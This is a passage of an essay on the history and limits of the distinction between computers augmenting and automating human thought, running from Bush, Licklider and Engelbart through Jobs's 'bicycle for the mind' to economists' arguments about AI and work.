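# Augmenting or automating human reasoning with computers: the distinction and its limits

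## Where the contrast between augmenting and automating thought came from

Computer designers have long distinguished between using a machine to help a person do a mental task, usually called augmentation, and having the machine do the task instead, usually called automation. The contrast took shape between 1945 and the early 1960s, when a computer filled a room and few people outside laboratories had used one. Steve Jobs later gave it a popular image when he called the computer a "bicycle for the mind".

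Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a mental task better or faster, or do one they otherwise couldn't, while the person still does part of it. Automation means having a machine carry out a task that a person did or could do. Judgement, as distinct from predicting the facts, means deciding what matters, what to aim for and what to do given the facts. For example, saying that snow will probably close a mountain pass by evening is a prediction, while deciding whether to risk crossing it is a judgement.

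Suppose a driver wants to reach an unfamiliar town. With a paper map, she traces the roads herself, guesses which route is quickest and decides whether the coast road is worth an extra half hour. The map augments her because she might never arrive without it, but she still finds the route herself. A navigation app compares the routes, predicts the travel time on each and shows her one to follow. She still steers, and she can ignore the suggestion. The app has automated the search for a route and augmented the drive, so which word fits depends on which task we mean. A driverless car also takes over the steering, and she only has to name the town.

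Even then she exercises some judgement, because she decides where to go and whether to go. The app is harder to classify. If its designers made the fastest route the default and she follows it, she has given up the coast road without considering it.

### Bush's desk and Ashby's amplifier

After coordinating the war work of some six thousand American scientists, Vannevar Bush turned to what they should do in peacetime. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) worried that researchers were publishing far more than anyone could find or use. He pointed out that Mendel's laws of genetics had been lost for a generation because the paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. He proposed the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm, with screens on top and levers for turning pages.

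The important part of the memex was the trail, a named chain of linked items. Libraries file items by class and subclass, but Bush thought the mind jumps from one thing to the next by association. The owner of a memex would bring up two items side by side and tap a key to join them permanently. In Bush's example, a man wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into tables on the elasticity of materials, adds a page of his own analysis, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend's memex.

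Bush also proposed to help the thinker by automating parts of thinking. Although he wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", he held that machines could take over wherever thinking "runs along an accepted groove", which for him included much more than arithmetic. He imagined a device that would draw conclusions from premises by formal logic, and others that would rearrange equations. The mathematician would still choose by intuition which manipulations to perform, but would leave the rest to the machine, as a motorist leaves the engine to run under the hood. Bush divided the work by a rough rule that choosing the data and the procedure is creative and whatever follows is repetitive.

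A decade later W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the idea a more mathematical form. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) started with the example of a crane. The driver does none of the lifting himself. He uses a lever to direct power that comes from coal or oil, so his strength grows only in the sense that he draws on another source. Ashby compared him to a small boy who appears to lift heavy weights while his father does the lifting.

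Ashby extended this idea to thought through selection, or picking one item from a set of possibilities. He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Suppose a water bath needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If the owner builds a thermostat that takes 1,000 bits of selection to design, it makes those 36,500 choices for him in a year, an amplification of about 36 times. Ashby argued that problem-solving is largely a matter of appropriate selection, since solving a puzzle means picking one answer out of many. Intelligence tests mostly measure this same ability, so if people can amplify selection, they can amplify intellectual power.

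The last step depends on equating intelligence with selection, which Ashby proposed cautiously, as something "not impossible". The argument also describes an odd sort of help, since the thermostat's owner stops regulating the water bath rather than getting better at it. By the definitions above, he has automated the job, although the phrase "intelligence amplifier" later came to be used for the opposite aim, augmentation. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, shows how little people may need to do. They build the machine and supply a criterion of success, but the designer need not know the range of alternatives from which the machine selects. Ashby hoped for a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society.

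### Licklider's three kinds of system

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider distinguished three very different ways people and computers can work together.

The oldest arrangement Licklider described was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from the engineer J. D. North. Here the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the equipment extends his arm or his eye. Licklider himself hoped for symbiosis, the biologists' word for two unlike organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and whose fruit feeds the insect's larva. He hoped that a person and a computer coupled that tightly would think in ways neither could alone.

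Between these, Licklider noticed a less attractive arrangement, which he suggested North might call the "humanly extended machine". Engineers had tried to automate a large control system completely, had fallen short, and had left people to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. The remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Such a system cannot run without a person, but Licklider refused to count it as symbiosis because of what the person does in it. Someone who sets the goals has a partner in Licklider's sense, while someone who fills gaps in the machine's abilities does not.

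Licklider wanted computers to help with two things in particular: working out what the problem is, as opposed to solving one already stated, and thinking fast enough to keep up with events. A battle would be over before a commander could get help from the computers of 1960. He would formulate his problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for a 47-second calculation that produced a sheet of paper 20 feet long.

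Licklider tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 to show that faster help was worth having. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. Once, he wanted to compare six sets of results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

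This is thin evidence. Licklider studied only himself, and he hoped he was not typical. A log of hours also cannot show whether the slow work taught him anything. Licklider counted those hours as time lost, but someone who spends an afternoon reconciling six definitions of a ratio may well understand the ratio better afterwards. It is harder to dismiss his observation that, to "an embarrassingly great extent", clerical feasibility decided what he attempted more than intellectual capability did. The tools he had, and those he lacked, were already shaping his judgement about which questions to pursue.

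He based his division of labour on the diary. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, evaluate the results and step in when something very improbable happened. Computers would do the routine work "that fill[s] the intervals between decisions": turning hypotheses into models, testing them against data, running simulations, transforming figures and drawing graphs. They might also make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where statistical analysis was possible, and do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though in a clearly secondary role.

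Licklider expected that in many operations the human's and the computer's contributions would blend so completely that nobody could separate them. In one case he described, a man and a computer both come up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that agrees with the man's intuition. He said this was not far-fetched, because the American air-defence system SAGE already suggested courses of action. It is unclear from his list of duties who made the decision in such a case.

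Licklider also wrote that instructions to computers specify courses, whereas instructions to people specify goals. His example was a traveller from Boston to Los Angeles, who sets out without a detailed route and keeps reducing the distance left to go. He hoped that computers would learn to accept goals too. A navigation app now does, but it then gives the driver a course, the kind of instruction Licklider associated with computers.

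He also doubted that the partnership would last. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He conceded that machines might eventually surpass people partly to avoid arguing with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", among whom he counted himself.

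### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, wrote the fullest of these early statements in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. People might work faster, find better solutions, or gain some understanding of a situation that had been too complex for them to understand at all. He had diplomats, lawyers and scientists in mind, and he wanted to develop a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks".

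Engelbart illustrated the idea with an architect working at a screen three feet on a side, assisted by a computer he called the "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a steep hillside, adjusts the excavation, views the structure from the road above and simulates its future occupants' day. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Meanwhile, his working lists grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design, and a colleague can load it and add notes.

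The second part of *Augmenting Human Intellect* treats such a person and his equipment as one system. Engelbart named it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. He explained the parts with the help of an office memo:

- The **human** brings senses, muscles and basic mental abilities, and the motives that direct them.
- **Language** is broader here than English or French. It covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them. An office worker who has the word "memorandum" also has the idea of a formal package of information for a certain set of readers.
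- **Artefacts** are physical objects, among them those for handling symbols, from the pencil to the computer.
- **Methodology** is the set of procedures and strategies by which someone organises the work: plan the memo, develop the content, compose the text, copy it, distribute it.
- **Training** brings the person's skill with the other means up to the point where they are of practical use.

Some steps happen entirely within the person, some entirely within the artefact, and the rest involve both. A manager can compose a one-paragraph memo in her head, but a long one takes pencil, paper and several drafts, so even her planning depends partly on the tools. Engelbart placed an "executive" capability above the separate steps, which calls on the right ability at the right moment and draws on habit, learned method, intuition and prejudice.

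Engelbart's group at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier", which had come up as a joke, because they did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. They later adopted it with a different meaning. In Engelbart's account, the whole H-LAM/T system becomes more intelligent, in the way that nerve cells together produce an intelligence that no single cell has. The owner of Ashby's thermostat can leave it to run, but Engelbart's system has no use without the person in it. He assumed that the key decision would come from the state of that person's mind, and that everything the system did beforehand served to produce that state.

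The user therefore changes. Engelbart asked readers to imagine a typewriter with a stylus that reads printed words and retypes them elsewhere, roughly what copying and pasting became. The direct effect is small, since it only makes rearranging text quicker. But a writer who can redraft easily can write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards, follow a more tangled line of argument, and keep elaborate files, which in turn permit still more complex procedures. One new ability reorganises the more complex abilities that depend on it, and brings into use simpler ones that had gone unused.

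Engelbart also considered how a worse tool would affect thinking. His group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger when they hurried, and had tired hands after copying a passage twice. Engelbart argued that if people had never had a better writing tool, record-keeping would have developed differently, and so would commerce and government. The effort of writing out long arguments would also have discouraged people from reasoning at length. He drew on a hypothesis he adapted from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. In Engelbart's version, the means people have for handling symbols outside the head affect both their language and how effectively they can think.

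The brick shows that a bad tool makes writing laborious. The consequences for civilisation are conjecture, and Engelbart asked the reader to assume the hypothesis for the sake of discussion. In a version published as a book chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he warned against reading the framework as "a detailed prediction or a collection of factual statements".

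Still, Engelbart's programme depended on users changing how they thought and worked. In his 1962 report, he recommended seeking quick gains by combining a computer and display, available to the user minute by minute, with new methods of thinking and working that took advantage of them. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which looks after his legacy, describes people and tools as "co-evolving". Augmentation in this original sense always involved changing the user as well as improving the tool. Critics who object that computers alter how their users think are therefore describing something Engelbart planned for. But he assumed the changes would be for the better, and his definition of increased capability lists only improvements.

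### Two laboratories near Stanford

Later writers have usually contrasted Engelbart with John McCarthy, the mathematician who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal with three colleagues. McCarthy came to Stanford in 1962 and built up an AI laboratory there, while Engelbart formed what became the Augmentation Research Center at SRI nearby. The Pentagon paid for both laboratories. The New York Times' *Fight to win future computers vs humans* (2011) puts the contrast starkly, saying that McCarthy's group "worked to replace the human mind" while Engelbart's worked to augment it. McCarthy's researchers believed that a thinking machine would take only a decade to build.

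John Markoff, who covered technology for the same newspaper and wrote the history *Machines of Loving Grace*, made the distinction almost as firmly in a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*. He described two philosophically different directions and two research communities "that don't really speak to each other". He traced the choice back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned American labour leaders around 1950 that software-controlled machines might destroy many of their members' jobs.

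The description fits the aims of the two laboratories. McCarthy's researchers, who worked on robots, computer vision, theorem proving and common-sense reasoning, wanted to build machines that could operate on their own, while Engelbart wanted to make people more capable.

McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford nevertheless built tools that people used to write, draw and program. Earnest (1995) recalls the laboratory from the inside in *SAIL Away*, and much of his story could come from a history of augmentation. McCarthy had proposed general-purpose time-sharing in 1959, so that many users could work interactively on one computer, and a year later Licklider listed time-sharing among the prerequisites of symbiosis. At Stanford, McCarthy's group developed an early text editor for display screens, and students wrote spelling checkers that spread to other sites. In 1971 the laboratory put a display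 terminal on everyone's desk. Several of its people, including Alan Kay and Larry Tesler, moved on to Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. Earnest helped to set up the laboratory and is plainly fond of it, so his claims that it was first deserve some caution.

SRI, Engelbart's own institute, also housed work on both sides. *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* (Nilsson, 1984) traces a major AI group there to Charles Rosen's interest in "learning machines" around 1960, before the augmentation report appeared. In 1969 SRI researchers developed Shakey, a robot that combined movement, perception and problem-solving, according to Stanford University's *A timeline of AI at Stanford*. The two sides also shared vocabulary. The online bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Ashby's paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in a 1956 volume that McCarthy edited with Claude Shannon.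 Engelbart wrote that through the slow improvement of language and tools "the development of 'artificial intelligence' has been going on for centuries".

McCarthy's best-documented quarrel was with Wiener. In *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, Markoff quotes McCarthy explaining in 1996 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. The dispute was about method and a person he disliked, not about whether computers should assist people or replace them.

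The two camps look more sharply divided in retrospect than they do in the documents of the time, and Markoff's own reporting partly corrects that impression. *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, his article about a reunion of McCarthy's group, credits three laboratories beside the Stanford campus with much of the invention of the personal computer. In the Robohub interview, he called it a paradox that the technologies that extend people's abilities can also displace them. He also estimated that about half of the AI field favoured keeping people in the loop, and he named three well-known AI researchers who regard Engelbart as their hero: Adam Cheyer, Eric Horvitz and Tom Gruber.

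## Steve Jobs's "bicycle for the mind" and what the comparison assumes

Engelbart explained augmentation in a long report for the Air Force. Steve Jobs, who co-founded Apple in 1976, had to explain computers to people who had never used one, so he called the computer a "bicycle for the mind", a comparison he drew from a magazine.

### The magazine article and the missing condor

The article was *Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, 1973), a history of bicycle engineering in Scientific American. It credited bicycle makers with bringing ball bearings and air-filled tyres into general use, and it compared how much energy various animals and machines use to travel. A chart plotted the calories each one uses per gram of body weight per kilometre against its weight. The calories are divided by weight because a mouse, being small, needs far less food than a man to cover a kilometre.

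A walking man uses about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, more than a horse, a salmon or a jet uses. On a bicycle he uses about 0.15 and goes three or four times faster. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is roughly 52 food calories per kilometre on foot and 10 on a bicycle. Wilson ranked the cyclist first in efficiency "among moving creatures and machines".

The bicycle adds no energy of its own but reduces how much the rider wastes. Muscles burn energy even when they only hold the body upright, and a walker also raises and lowers his body with each step. A cyclist sits and turns the pedals smoothly with his thigh muscles, the strongest he has. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler*, which has since updated the chart for the magazine's 180th birthday, makes a more modest claim than the original, placing cyclists among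 the most efficient land travellers and roughly in line with animals that swim.

Jobs was using the comparison by about 1980. In a talk from around then, preserved on a 22-minute video that Regis McKenna gave to the Computer History Museum, he begins the analogy but "doesn't quite drive it home", according to Elmer-DeWitt's *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as 'bicycles for the mind'* (2011). The Loop's *Steve Jobs and the bicycle analogy* (2019) quotes Jobs from about the same time calling the personal computer "a new kind of bicycle" and "a new man-machine partnership", a phrase that resembles Licklider's language.

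*Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, an essay by the neuroscientist Tim Requarth in his newsletter The Third Hemisphere, quotes a 1981 interview in which Jobs said that the condor ranked as the most efficient traveller, with humans about a third of the way down the list, until somebody tested a human on a bicycle. He took this to show that people can make a tool to "amplify an inherent ability". Jobs told the story again, in much the same words, in a 1990 film about the Library of Congress. The Marginalian's *Steve Jobs on Why Computers Are Like a Bicycle for the Mind* (2011) transcribes the passage, in which he concludes that the computer is "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds".

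Wilson never mentions a condor, in his text or in the chart's caption. In *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind*, Reed, who looked at the chart, reports that the bird "was not on the list". He also points to a 1980 Apple advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that repeated the mistake. Wilson also doesn't describe anyone testing a cyclist against the animals. The chart adds a single point, for the bicycle, to data that Vance Tucker of Duke University had already compiled.

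The error about the condor doesn't affect the argument, but confusing energy efficiency with speed might. Andy Hertzfeld, who worked on the Macintosh, remembers a two-page Apple advertisement in Scientific American. According to his account, reprinted in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012), the advertisement explained that many species run faster than humans but a human on a bicycle beats them all. Either the advertisement or Hertzfeld's memory had replaced energy with speed. Wilson's chart ranks travelers by how far they go on the same amount of energy, so jets and cars rank below the cyclist although they are much faster.

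Scientific American also ran an advertisement for itself featuring Jobs, then 25, as a satisfied reader. It shows what people expected of the new machines, though it doesn't mention a bicycle. In the copy, Jobs gives Apple's principle as "one person, one computer". The copy also describes physicians keeping up with new developments by answering diagnostic questions from the Apple, whereas Licklider had wanted people to ask the questions.

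The phrase nearly gave the Macintosh a different name. Jef Raskin, who had named the project after his favourite apple, had to take extended leave in February 1981. Jobs and a colleague, Rod Holt, decided to rename it, partly to distance it from Raskin, and Holt soon announced that it was called "Bicycle". Hertzfeld, who dates the story to April 1981, recalls that for a few weeks Holt reprimanded anyone who said "Macintosh", and then gave up.

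In an internal design document from 1980, which Dan Cohen quotes, Raskin wondered whether computers would encourage people to educate themselves or would serve mainly as entertainment, and whether the designer of a personal computer was "doing good or evil".

### What the rider still does

When Jobs compared a computer user to a cyclist, he assumed that several things true of cyclists are also true of computer users. A cyclist supplies the power and steers. She keeps the ability that the bicycle builds on, since pedalling exercises her legs and she can walk home if the chain breaks. Her gains can also be measured by standards older than the bicycle, because people on foot already cared how far they could get and how tired they would be.

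The early Apple computers arguably came close to fitting the bicycle comparison. In a 1977 interview reprinted in *Make Something Wonderful*, Jobs said that the real thing the machine was doing at that point was "to teach people how to program the computer". He compared this to taking apart a 1955 Chevrolet. An owner who had to write her own programs was certainly supplying effort, as a cyclist does. It is less clear that the bicycle comparison fits what people do with computers now.

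The user of a pocket calculator presses the keys and the circuits do the arithmetic, so she is closer to Ashby's crane driver than to a cyclist in how much of the power she supplies. She does steer, as a cyclist does, because she chooses the sum and the same keys always produce the same answer. The gain in speed and accuracy is also easy to measure, since people were timing and checking sums long before calculators existed. But while cycling exercises the legs, using a calculator gives her no practice at dividing, so she may lose the ability to do long division.

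A search engine does some of the hunting for information that filled Licklider's diary. The user picks the words and reads the results, but the ranking largely determines which pages she reads, so she shares the steering with whoever designed the ranking. She can tell that she found a known document faster than she would have in a library, but she can't easily tell whether she found the best documents on an unfamiliar subject, because she rarely sees the ones ranked low. She may well get plenty of practice at judging sources, though only those she sees.

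The comparison fits recommendation feeds worst. A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that an app selects for each user, usually by predicting what she will watch or click on. The user supplies almost no power. She influences the direction somewhat, because the app learns from what she watches and she can block things she dislikes, but the company decides what the selection is meant to achieve. It is also hard to say what would correspond to walking. The app can count minutes and clicks, but an increase in either doesn't show that the user has become more efficient, since she may have meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for an hour.

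A chatbot can be more or less like a bicycle, depending on how someone uses it. A student who writes an essay and asks which paragraph is weakest has done most of the work herself, while one who types in the title and hands in the result has done almost none. It is harder to assess how much the user is steering. If a man asks a chatbot to word his resignation letter, the draft might offer to stay for two months. He can delete the offer, but he had not thought of making one, and now he has to decide whether to keep it. He can measure the time he saved on the letter, but he has no comparable way to measure whether the offer is a good idea.

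This last problem goes beyond chatbots. Wilson's chart compares ways of covering a distance, but deciding whether the trip is worth making is a matter of judgement, as this report uses the term. Jobs's comparison leaves judgement entirely with the user, but only because it assumes she has chosen her destination before she gets on the bicycle.

### Illich and the car

Real bicycles changed where people wanted to go, even though riders supplied all the power and did all the steering. Wilson quotes the inventor Hiram P. Maxim, who thought engineers had not built cars earlier because the bicycle "had not directed men's minds" to the possibility of travelling long distances independently by road. Until then they had thought the railway was good enough. Maxim wrote that the bicycle created a demand that neither railways nor the bicycle itself could satisfy, so people wanted cars. Wilson also suggests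 that cycling got young Victorian women out of stuffy homes and played a part in the early movement towards equality.

Wilson doubted that the car had been a good answer, and the social critic Ivan Illich went much further in the same years. In *Energy And Equity*, Illich (1978) gives the same figure of 0.15 calories and praises the bicycle as "the perfect transducer" for human energy, meaning that it converts bodily effort into movement with very little loss. He adds that a Chinese worker could buy a durable bicycle for a fraction of the working hours that an American spent paying for a car.

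Illich used the bicycle to argue against motor vehicles. He held that, past a certain point, faster vehicles change their surroundings so much that people can no longer do without them. If most households in a town buy cars, shops can move to the outskirts, where land is cheaper, and people who still walk can no longer reach them. Walking becomes less useful, even for people who never wanted a car. A calculation of what each driver gains per trip would not include this loss or the longer distances that caused it.

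The same thing can happen with computers. Once employers accept applications only online, a job-seeker needs a computer just to apply for jobs she could once have applied for without one. Falcone makes a similar argument in *The Origin of HyperCard in the Breakdown of the Bicycle*, where he calls today's computers "a car for the mind". Cars are easier and more comfortable than bicycles, he writes, but they also brought sprawl, pollution and crashes, and some people work terrible jobs to keep an old car running.

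The argument is harder to apply to thinking than to transport. Illich could express his limit as a speed, and nobody has an equivalent unit for mental tools. Writing and printing also changed society until people could hardly manage without them, and few would want to undo that. Still, Wilson and Illich both used the cyclist's efficiency to argue that people should often settle for the less powerful machine. Jobs took the efficiency comparison from the magazine but left out that conclusion, and Apple's advertisement for the Apple III promoted the machine's power, claiming more memory than any other personal computer.

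### Electric bicycles, trains and scaffolding

Since chatbots became popular, several writers have updated the comparison by adding a motor to the bicycle. The software engineer and educator Greg Wilson (not the Wilson who wrote the 1973 article) has argued that if a computer is a bicycle for the mind, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are electric bicycles. Electric bicycles let many people cover distances and climb hills they couldn't before, and he thinks they are better for everyone than cars. But he also calls them a menace to pedestrians and ordinary cyclists, and more harmful to the environment than what they replace. Companies also use them in ways that weaken local businesses, he says. Restaurants know that cheap delivery is slowly putting them out of business, but they would close sooner if they refused to take part.

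In this version the rider no longer supplies all the power, though she may still pedal. The bigger change is that other people are on the road. Jobs compared a lone cyclist with a lone walker, so his comparison left out any harm to others.

Watters, in *Derailleur of the Mind*, welcomes that addition but has a more basic complaint about the original line, which she treats as a marketing slogan. Apple promised individual creativity where IBM promised an efficient office, but she points out that both still aimed for efficiency and productivity. In her view, the personal computer brought "the ideology of optimization" home from work. If she is right, adding a motor to the bicycle doesn't help much, because the mistake was to measure thinking by its efficiency. Her reading fits Apple's business advertisements better than it fits the Jobs of 1977, who was excited about people learning to program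 for its own sake.

Another revision, kau.sh's *motorbike for the mind*, compares AI to a motorbike, on which the rider covers great distances while the muscles she once relied on waste away. Requarth develops this idea at greater length, comparing AI to a train. His essay is evidently the source of RealClearBooks' *Why AI Is a Train, Not a Bicycle* (19 May 2026), which opens with the same paragraph.

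Requarth noticed that technology executives had replaced Jobs's bicycle with a steam engine. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in early 2023 that "we went from the bicycle to the steam engine". The investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla have made similar comparisons. To show what the new comparison leaves out, Requarth quotes a cycling enthusiast from 1878, who wrote that on a bicycle "you are traveling" and "not being traveled". A steam train replaces the traveller's effort, so by Jobs's definition it doesn't amplify an inherent ability. Requarth thinks the executives care only about arriving, whereas the effort of the journey makes a person fit and teaches her the country.

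His main example is a study of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. They had adopted rifles and snowmobiles, which changed how they hunted but still required them to understand the land. Satellite navigation let a hunter travel successfully while knowing very little about the land. This is a useful correction to theories that sort tools by power, since a snowmobile is more powerful than a satellite receiver by any ordinary measure.

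The train is a less convincing image for AI as a whole. Requarth mentions research in which programmers who asked an AI for explanations, or used it to check their understanding, kept learning, while those who handed over the task did not. This suggests that the same tool can be a bicycle or a train, depending on how people use it. He also reads a lot about the executives' values into a figure of speech. And the train comparison is mostly about effort. A train passenger still chooses the destination, so the image does little to explain how a machine might affect that choice.

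Around New Year 2026, Nadella returned to Jobs's phrase in "Looking Ahead to 2026", the first entry on a personal blog that Business Today's *From 'AI Slop' to substance* (2026) identifies as "sn scratchpad". He wanted a new concept that would build on the phrase, so that people would always think of AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute", as quoted in The Hans India's *Satya Nadella*. eWeek's *Embrace AI as 'Cognitive Amplifier' Urges Microsoft CEO* (2026) reports that he also asked for a new "theory of the mind". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explains that he meant an account of how people relate to one another once they all have AI as a cognitive amplifier, and that he called this a question of product design.

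Nadella's version is more social than "one person, one computer", and it explicitly rules out replacement, which the steam engine comparison did not. But scaffolding supports a building from outside while others do the work, and builders normally take it down when the building can stand. A designer who took the image seriously would help users until they could manage alone. Microsoft, however, sells AI assistants by subscription, so it earns more if users keep needing them.

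Jobs was selling computers when he compared them to bicycles, and Hoffman and Khosla have invested in AI companies. Greg Wilson came to the subject as an educator, and Watters and Requarth as writers. A seller can still be right about the product, and Jobs's comparison suited a machine that its owners had to program. But the sellers' comparisons describe only what the user gains, and it was mostly people with nothing to sell who asked how the technology affects the user's own abilities or other people.

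## The view that augmentation is a choice designers can make

Satya Nadella asked for AI that supports people instead of replacing them, and called this a question of product design. Several economists had already worked out this position in detail. They hold that inventors can use the same technology to build tools that make workers more capable or tools that make them unnecessary. Firms and governments influence which kind inventors build, and most of these economists think current incentives favour replacement.

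### Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a machine would try to imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have pursued this goal too single-mindedly. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that a machine with the same abilities as people becomes a substitute for them, so employers need them less, while a machine that helps people do something they could never do before makes them more valuable, because the work still requires them.

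Brynjolfsson is concerned with power as well as wages. A worker who knows something her firm needs can hold out for better pay and a say in decisions, since nobody can take the knowledge from her and sell it. Once software contains the same knowledge, its owner can copy it or sell it. He accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but people who were no longer needed for production would have little leverage if the owners of the machines later decided to share less. He calls this situation, in which people without power have no way to improve their position, the Turing Trap. He compares it to free trade, where economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had grown more powerful.

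Brynjolfsson's main historical evidence is that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He infers that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the last two centuries, since an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, yet demand for flights grew so quickly that airlines employed more pilots. The wage figure is weaker evidence than the pilot example, because automation also raises what wages can buy by making goods such as cloth cheaper. A long rise in wages therefore doesn't show how much augmentation and automation each contributed.

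To show that augmentation creates more value than automation, he imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure but no modern medicine, because automating every existing task only makes existing things cheaper. Similarly, he writes, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

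The bookshop example fits the claim about value better than the claim about bargaining power. Brynjolfsson describes Amazon as augmenting its customers, who got more choice and could shop at any hour. The booksellers whose shops lost those customers did not become harder to replace. A tool can therefore augment one group and weaken another, so we need to know whom it augments before we can predict who gains.

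Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation is worth more than automation, but that the incentives of researchers, managers and governments lead people to keep choosing automation. Copying a human ability is a convenient project for a professor to give a graduate student, because people already show that the ability is possible and useful. A manager can swap a machine into one step of a process without rethinking the rest, and labour is usually the largest item in the budget. The US government taxed labour income at a top federal rate of 37 per cent in 2021, compared with 20 per cent for long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The firm without employees generates much less tax, because there are no wages subject to payroll or income tax.

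He would remove this bias from the tax system, or even reverse it, and let firms find the best uses of AI. He doesn't want officials to pick technologies, because he doubts they could tell in advance which ones augment people. He concedes that "most technologies have elements of each" and that much depends on how people deploy them. So the choice he has in mind is mostly to shift many small decisions in one direction, as a carbon tax does, without anyone having to label each machine correctly.

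Payroll data suggest that the distinction between augmentation and automation matters for employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP payroll records to follow US employment after generative AI spread. They found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline occurred mainly in occupations where AI automates work, and much less where it augments work. In a revised version with data up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

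These studies compare occupations that may differ in other ways, so they can't prove that automation caused the gap. The 2025 version found that firms adjusted mainly by changing the number of people they employed, and less by changing pay. That fits the idea that young workers have become easier to do without, but it isn't a direct measure of bargaining power.

### Autor and Manyika on automation that falls short

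In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google apply the distinction to individual tools. They divide tools into those for automation, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, and those for collaboration, such as chain saws and stethoscopes. An automatic transmission has the necessary expertise built in, so a driver doesn't need to learn to use a clutch. A stethoscope is useful only to someone who knows what to listen for.

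They accept that one product can contain both kinds of tool. A word processor lays out the page by itself while the writer decides what to put on it. But they claim that AI can't automate and collaborate "at the same time in the same task". The navigation app described earlier is consistent with this, since it automated one task and augmented another. Some critics deny that anyone can separate automation from augmentation so clearly, even within a single task.

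Autor and Manyika think the distinction matters because a tool designed to automate a task that fails to do so is also bad at helping a person do it. An automation tool has to work almost every time, since nobody would put up with a lift that often got stuck between floors. A laser level can help a builder without being perfect, because she is still building the house and can use her own skill alongside it. When a tool meant for full automation fails, someone has to take over. That person has had little to do until then, so they may be out of practice and may not know what has gone wrong. The operators of Licklider's "humanly extended machine" were in much the same position.

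Their main example is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, a fairly routine problem that usually passes. The autopilot couldn't fly without airspeed data, so it switched off, as designed, and returned control to the pilots. They faced at least 19 warning and caution messages and some inconsistent information, and they had little recent experience of flying by hand. They put a working aircraft into a stall and never recovered, though lowering the nose and keeping the wings level would have saved it.

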